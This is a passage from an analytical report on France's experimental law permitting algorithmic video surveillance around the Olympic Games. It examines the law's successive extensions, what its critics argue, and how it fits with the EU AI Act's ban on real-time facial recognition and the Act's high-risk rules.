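La Quadrature du Net calls this history a "strategy of small steps". Parliament introduced the software for the Games, in a law that already applied beyond them, then used the next Games to prolong its use and a public order law to extend it to buildings. The organisation argues that because each step looks modest, the public never gets a real debate on whether it wants the technology at all. Human Rights Watch also warned that the experiment could become permanent. In June 2024, before the evaluation existed, the national human rights commission described the software as a continuation of the authorities' existing plans for monitoring public space (CNCDH, 2024).

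The case for more testing is that there was too little time before the 2024 Games. During the debate on the Winter Games bill, a rapporteur told the Assemblée nationale's law committee that time had run short in 2024, and gave algorithmic video surveillance as one of two examples. Live use did begin only about three months before the Games, and it mostly tested one company's product. According to another report for the Assemblée nationale, the lessons of 2024 would not fully apply to the 2030 Games. Software calibrated for metro corridors may well perform differently in an Alpine resort.

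These arguments support a better test, which would compare several products, measure missed events as well as false alerts, and set in advance the results that would lead Parliament to drop a use. They do not justify police use of the software at permanently exposed buildings, since a few such sites for a fixed period would provide enough extra data. They also do not justify keeping abandoned-object detection on the list unchanged after its results at SNCF.

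The warning has proved largely right about time and place. An experiment planned to last less than two years may now run, with an interruption, for more than seven, and it no longer depends on events. The warning has not proved right about everything, as the ban on biometric data has survived both extensions. In 2026 a joint committee of the two houses also removed an amendment by the deputy Paul Midy that would have legalised similar software in supermarkets. La Quadrature du Net, which opposed the amendment, notes that shops still use the software even though the Conseil d'État and the CNIL consider it illegal.

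Calling the system an experiment also has a legal effect. The Conseil's 2023 instruction to take account of the evaluation applies when Parliament decides whether to make the system permanent. Parliament could keep and enlarge the system by extending the experiment, without formally making that decision. The instruction will matter at the end of 2030 only if there is a new evaluation to consider, and in September 2026 La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the government would reappoint the committee.

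## How the law fits with the EU AI Act

The Conseil constitutionnel did not test Article 10 against EU law, and in May 2023 the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was still a draft. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, during the Paris Games. It bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, but Article 10 does not conflict with this ban because the ban does not cover software that only detects events. It is less clear whether other parts of the Act cover such software.

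### Christakis on the facial recognition rules

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Five days later, Christakis's chair held a workshop with Microsoft on the Act's facial recognition rules. Officials from the Commission, the CNIL and Europol took part, as did police, members of parliament and civil society groups. Christakis and Mathias Becuywe drew on the discussion for *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* (European Law Blog, 2021), which covers only the Commission's original proposal.

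The draft AI Act banned police from using biometric data to identify people in public places in real time, with three exceptions. EU law already let police process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and some workshop participants saw little new in the ban itself. Christakis and Becuywe thought the draft did change the law because it ruled out some uses entirely, such as identifying people at a protest, and required police to get approval from a court or an independent authority before using the technology. They considered the approval procedure the more important change.

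They also argued that the Commission was trying to "nationalise" the debate about a ban. The ban would apply everywhere by default, and a country wanting to use an exception would have to adopt its own rules. They attributed this approach to the EU's division of powers, which leaves policing and national security largely to the member states. The chair's longer workshop report, *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, adds that this could leave Europe with a patchwork of rules.

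In March 2024 Christakis returned to the subject with Theodoros Karathanasis in *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, a guide to the nearly final text. The European Parliament had wanted a complete ban on live identification in public, while the Council, which represents national governments, had wanted wider exceptions. Christakis and Karathanasis concluded that the Commission's approach had prevailed, with tighter limits on the exceptions. They pointed out that any use an exception allows still counts as "high-risk", the Act's category for systems that are legal but subject to strict requirements.

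Both pieces explain the rules without arguing for or against live facial recognition. Neither discusses software that detects events, so they do not settle how the Act applies to the French experiment.

### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(h) of the final Act bans the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The ban covers only uses that meet every part of this description. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each part with examples, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

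| Part of the ban | Meaning | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification | Comparing a person's biometric data with a database to establish who they are | Matching faces with police photos | Checking a traveller's face against their passport |
| Remote | The person takes no active part | Surveillance cameras on a metro station ceiling | A gate that passengers approach to use a biometric ticket |
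| Real-time | There is no significant delay | Screening people as they enter a concert | Searching the footage after the concert |
| Publicly accessible space | An undetermined number of people can enter, even if they need a ticket | A stadium or railway station | A prison or border control area |
| Law enforcement purpose | Police, or others acting for them, want to prevent or investigate crime or protect public security | A shopping centre looks for shoplifters on behalf of the police | A shopping centre does so on its own behalf |

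People are active participants in identification only if they consciously step in front of a camera installed for that purpose, so a sign announcing the cameras is not enough. A delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place by the time the system identifies them.

The ban applies to using a system, not to selling or installing it. In an example from the guidelines, a city's police may install cameras capable of facial recognition, object detection and crowd movement analysis, but may not use them to identify everyone who passes. The Act therefore does not stop a supplier from offering event detection and facial recognition in the same product.

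A use outside the ban in Article 5(1)(h) can still break data protection law, as Christakis and Becuywe stressed in 2021. The guidelines mention a French football club that could not lawfully use live facial recognition to identify its supporters, even though the ban does not cover a private club acting for itself.

### The exceptions

Police may use live identification if it is strictly necessary for one of these aims:

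- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- locating or identifying someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

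The first draft had a list of 32 offences and a threshold of three years.

Police can use any of the exceptions only if their member state has adopted national rules that specify which aims and crimes it accepts. The state must then notify the Commission of those rules within 30 days.

Even where national rules exist, police may search only for specific people. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and obtain approval for each use from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data.

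### The three examples under the Act

Software that flags a person lying on the ground does not break the ban, because it does not compare anyone with a reference database, which the European Commission considers indispensable for identification.

Following someone across cameras by their red coat alone is probably also outside the ban, but the guidelines are less clear about this. Under them, systems for following people can count as biometric identification, for example when police want to see which way a suspect is escaping. But the Act's definition of biometric identification still requires biometric data, and the guidelines exclude clothing when they discuss sorting people into biometric categories.

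If the software also uses the person's gait or build, it processes biometric data. Following the person in real time is then remote biometric identification, for which police need an exception, if a description taken from the first camera counts as a "reference database" for the others. The guidelines do not settle whether it does, although their example of the escaping suspect suggests that the Commission favours a broad reading.

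When police compare faces at a station entrance with a watchlist in real time, their use of the technology meets every condition of the ban. The guidelines reject general searches of this kind, such as scanning people at a festival in the hope of finding wanted criminals, or scanning football fans against a list that mixes suspected burglars, people of interest to intelligence services and vulnerable people. But police may be able to look for one man at the festival if he is wanted for drug trafficking under a European Arrest Warrant, they have his photograph and they have reason to believe he will be there.

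### Whether behaviour detection falls into another category

The Act also regulates biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. Under data protection law, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act has no such requirement, so posture can be biometric data even if thousands of people could have the same posture. Software that labels someone as having fallen therefore arguably categorises that person biometrically. In a footnote on categorisation, the European Commission cites an older opinion by EU data protection authorities that covers the "detection of behaviour".

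Critics who call behaviour detection biometric therefore have a stronger argument under the AI Act than under data protection law, but it makes little practical difference. The Act bans biometric categorisation only when it is meant to reveal someone's race, sexual orientation or sex life, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views or trade union membership. It treats other biometric categorisation as high-risk only if it concerns sensitive or protected characteristics, which do not include having fallen over. The Act's wider definition also leaves the French ban on biometric data unchanged, because data protection law keeps its own definition.

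Under the EU AI Act, emotion recognition means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. It does not include detecting pain or fatigue, or simply detecting an obvious gesture or movement. None of the eight events in the French decree requires the software to infer what anyone feels or intends. If a supplier added a function that flagged people as aggressive, that would be emotion recognition. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. The guidelines apply this rule to police who screen the emotions of football fans.

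Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has a separate entry for law enforcement. It covers lie detectors and tools that assess a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, evaluate evidence, or profile people while police detect, investigate or prosecute crimes. Detecting a fire or a crowd surge fits none of these categories.

A person who enters a prohibited area is a harder case. An alert about that person is probably not profiling, because the software responds to a position in the picture and does not assess the person, and because entering a prohibited area is not always a crime. But EU law defines profiling broadly, as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as behaviour, location or movements, so a court could disagree. The guidelines do not help because they deal with prohibited practices.

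Christakis and Karathanasis expected many suppliers to avoid the high-risk category through an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. In the final Act, that exemption excludes systems that profile people, so suppliers could not use it if a court accepted the profiling argument. On the more likely reading, the software allowed by Article 10 of the French law is neither banned nor high-risk.

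### What applies now

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live identification, with its exceptions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Penalties for breaking the bans | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
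| Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement does not give police more time to comply with the ban or remove the conditions for using an exception. The European Commission expected police to assess the effect on fundamental rights even before the high-risk duties applied. The delay matters more for facial recognition on recorded footage, because the additional safeguards for police who use it are among the postponed high-risk duties.

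The delay affects the French experiment only if some of its alerts count as profiling. In that case, the duties on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight would apply from December 2027, three years before the extended experiment ends. Article 10 of the French law already imposes some similar duties, including human control and risk management.

### The dispute over precedent

On 17 March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, about 40 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to the Assemblée nationale, warning that France would set "a surveillance precedent of the kind never before seen in Europe". Greens/EFA published their letter as *Vote to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (2023). The signatories came from five political groups, from the left to the conservative ECR, according to Agence Europe's *Forty MEPs call on French Parliament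 to stop its plan*. According to a European Pirates press release, they included Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the Act.

A week later, Amnesty International (2023) said that the French decision "undermines the EU's ongoing efforts to regulate AI". It also claimed that France was the first EU country to legalise AI-powered surveillance.

The French government presented the software as a way to keep millions of visitors safe and denied that it would process biometric data, according to The Jakarta Post's *France looks to AI-powered surveillance to secure Olympics* (2023). If the software processed no biometric data, the experiment fell outside the Commission's proposed ban, which covered only biometric identification.

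The final text supports the government on this legal point. Some opponents of biometric surveillance also recognised that the ban would have to be broader to cover such software. The website of Patrick Breyer, the MEP who initiated the letter, describes an event in the European Parliament where speakers asked negotiators to add behavioural analysis and crowd control to the ban. The final Act did not ban either. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the Act "largely disappointing" in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*.

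Amnesty's claim that France undermined the negotiations is harder to assess, because it concerns political influence. The Commission had included the three exceptions in its draft almost two years before the French vote, and Christakis and Karathanasis do not connect the Olympics law with the fact that the exceptions were kept in the history they give. If France influenced the ban, it more likely did so by arguing for facial recognition directly. Christakis and Becuywe report that, before the 2021 draft, France was one of several countries that told the Commission that important security reasons could justify facial recognition in public under strict conditions.

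The Act leaves event detection largely unregulated, so other member states can pass laws like Article 10 as long as they comply with data protection law and respect fundamental rights. The MEPs' warning about precedent therefore does not depend on any breach of the Act.

### Whether France could authorise live facial recognition

France could authorise police to use live facial recognition within the three exceptions, but it would need different legislation because Article 10 bans the use of biometric data.

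In 2021, Christakis and Becuywe noticed that the draft Act did not say whether the necessary "national law" had to come from a parliament, and called this an oversight. They pointed out that under the EU's police data protection directive, a government regulation can be enough if the country's constitution allows it. The French constitution requires Parliament to set the main rules on civil liberties, so a decree alone would almost certainly not be enough. Members of parliament could then ask the Conseil constitutionnel to review the law. The Conseil's approval of Article 10 would be of limited help to the government, because it covered a system without facial recognition.

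The new law could let police look for a known terrorism suspect near a stadium, but not scan every crowd at a major event as a general precaution. The European Commission specifically rules out live facial recognition in the street for general security, crime prevention or concerns about overcrowding. Disorder like that at the 2022 Champions League final would therefore not justify it without a specific threat or suspect that fits an exception.

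The AI Act does not ban facial recognition for staff and athletes at the gates, because they present themselves to the camera. France would therefore not need an exception to use it, though it would still have to comply with data protection law. The government gave up this use in 2022.
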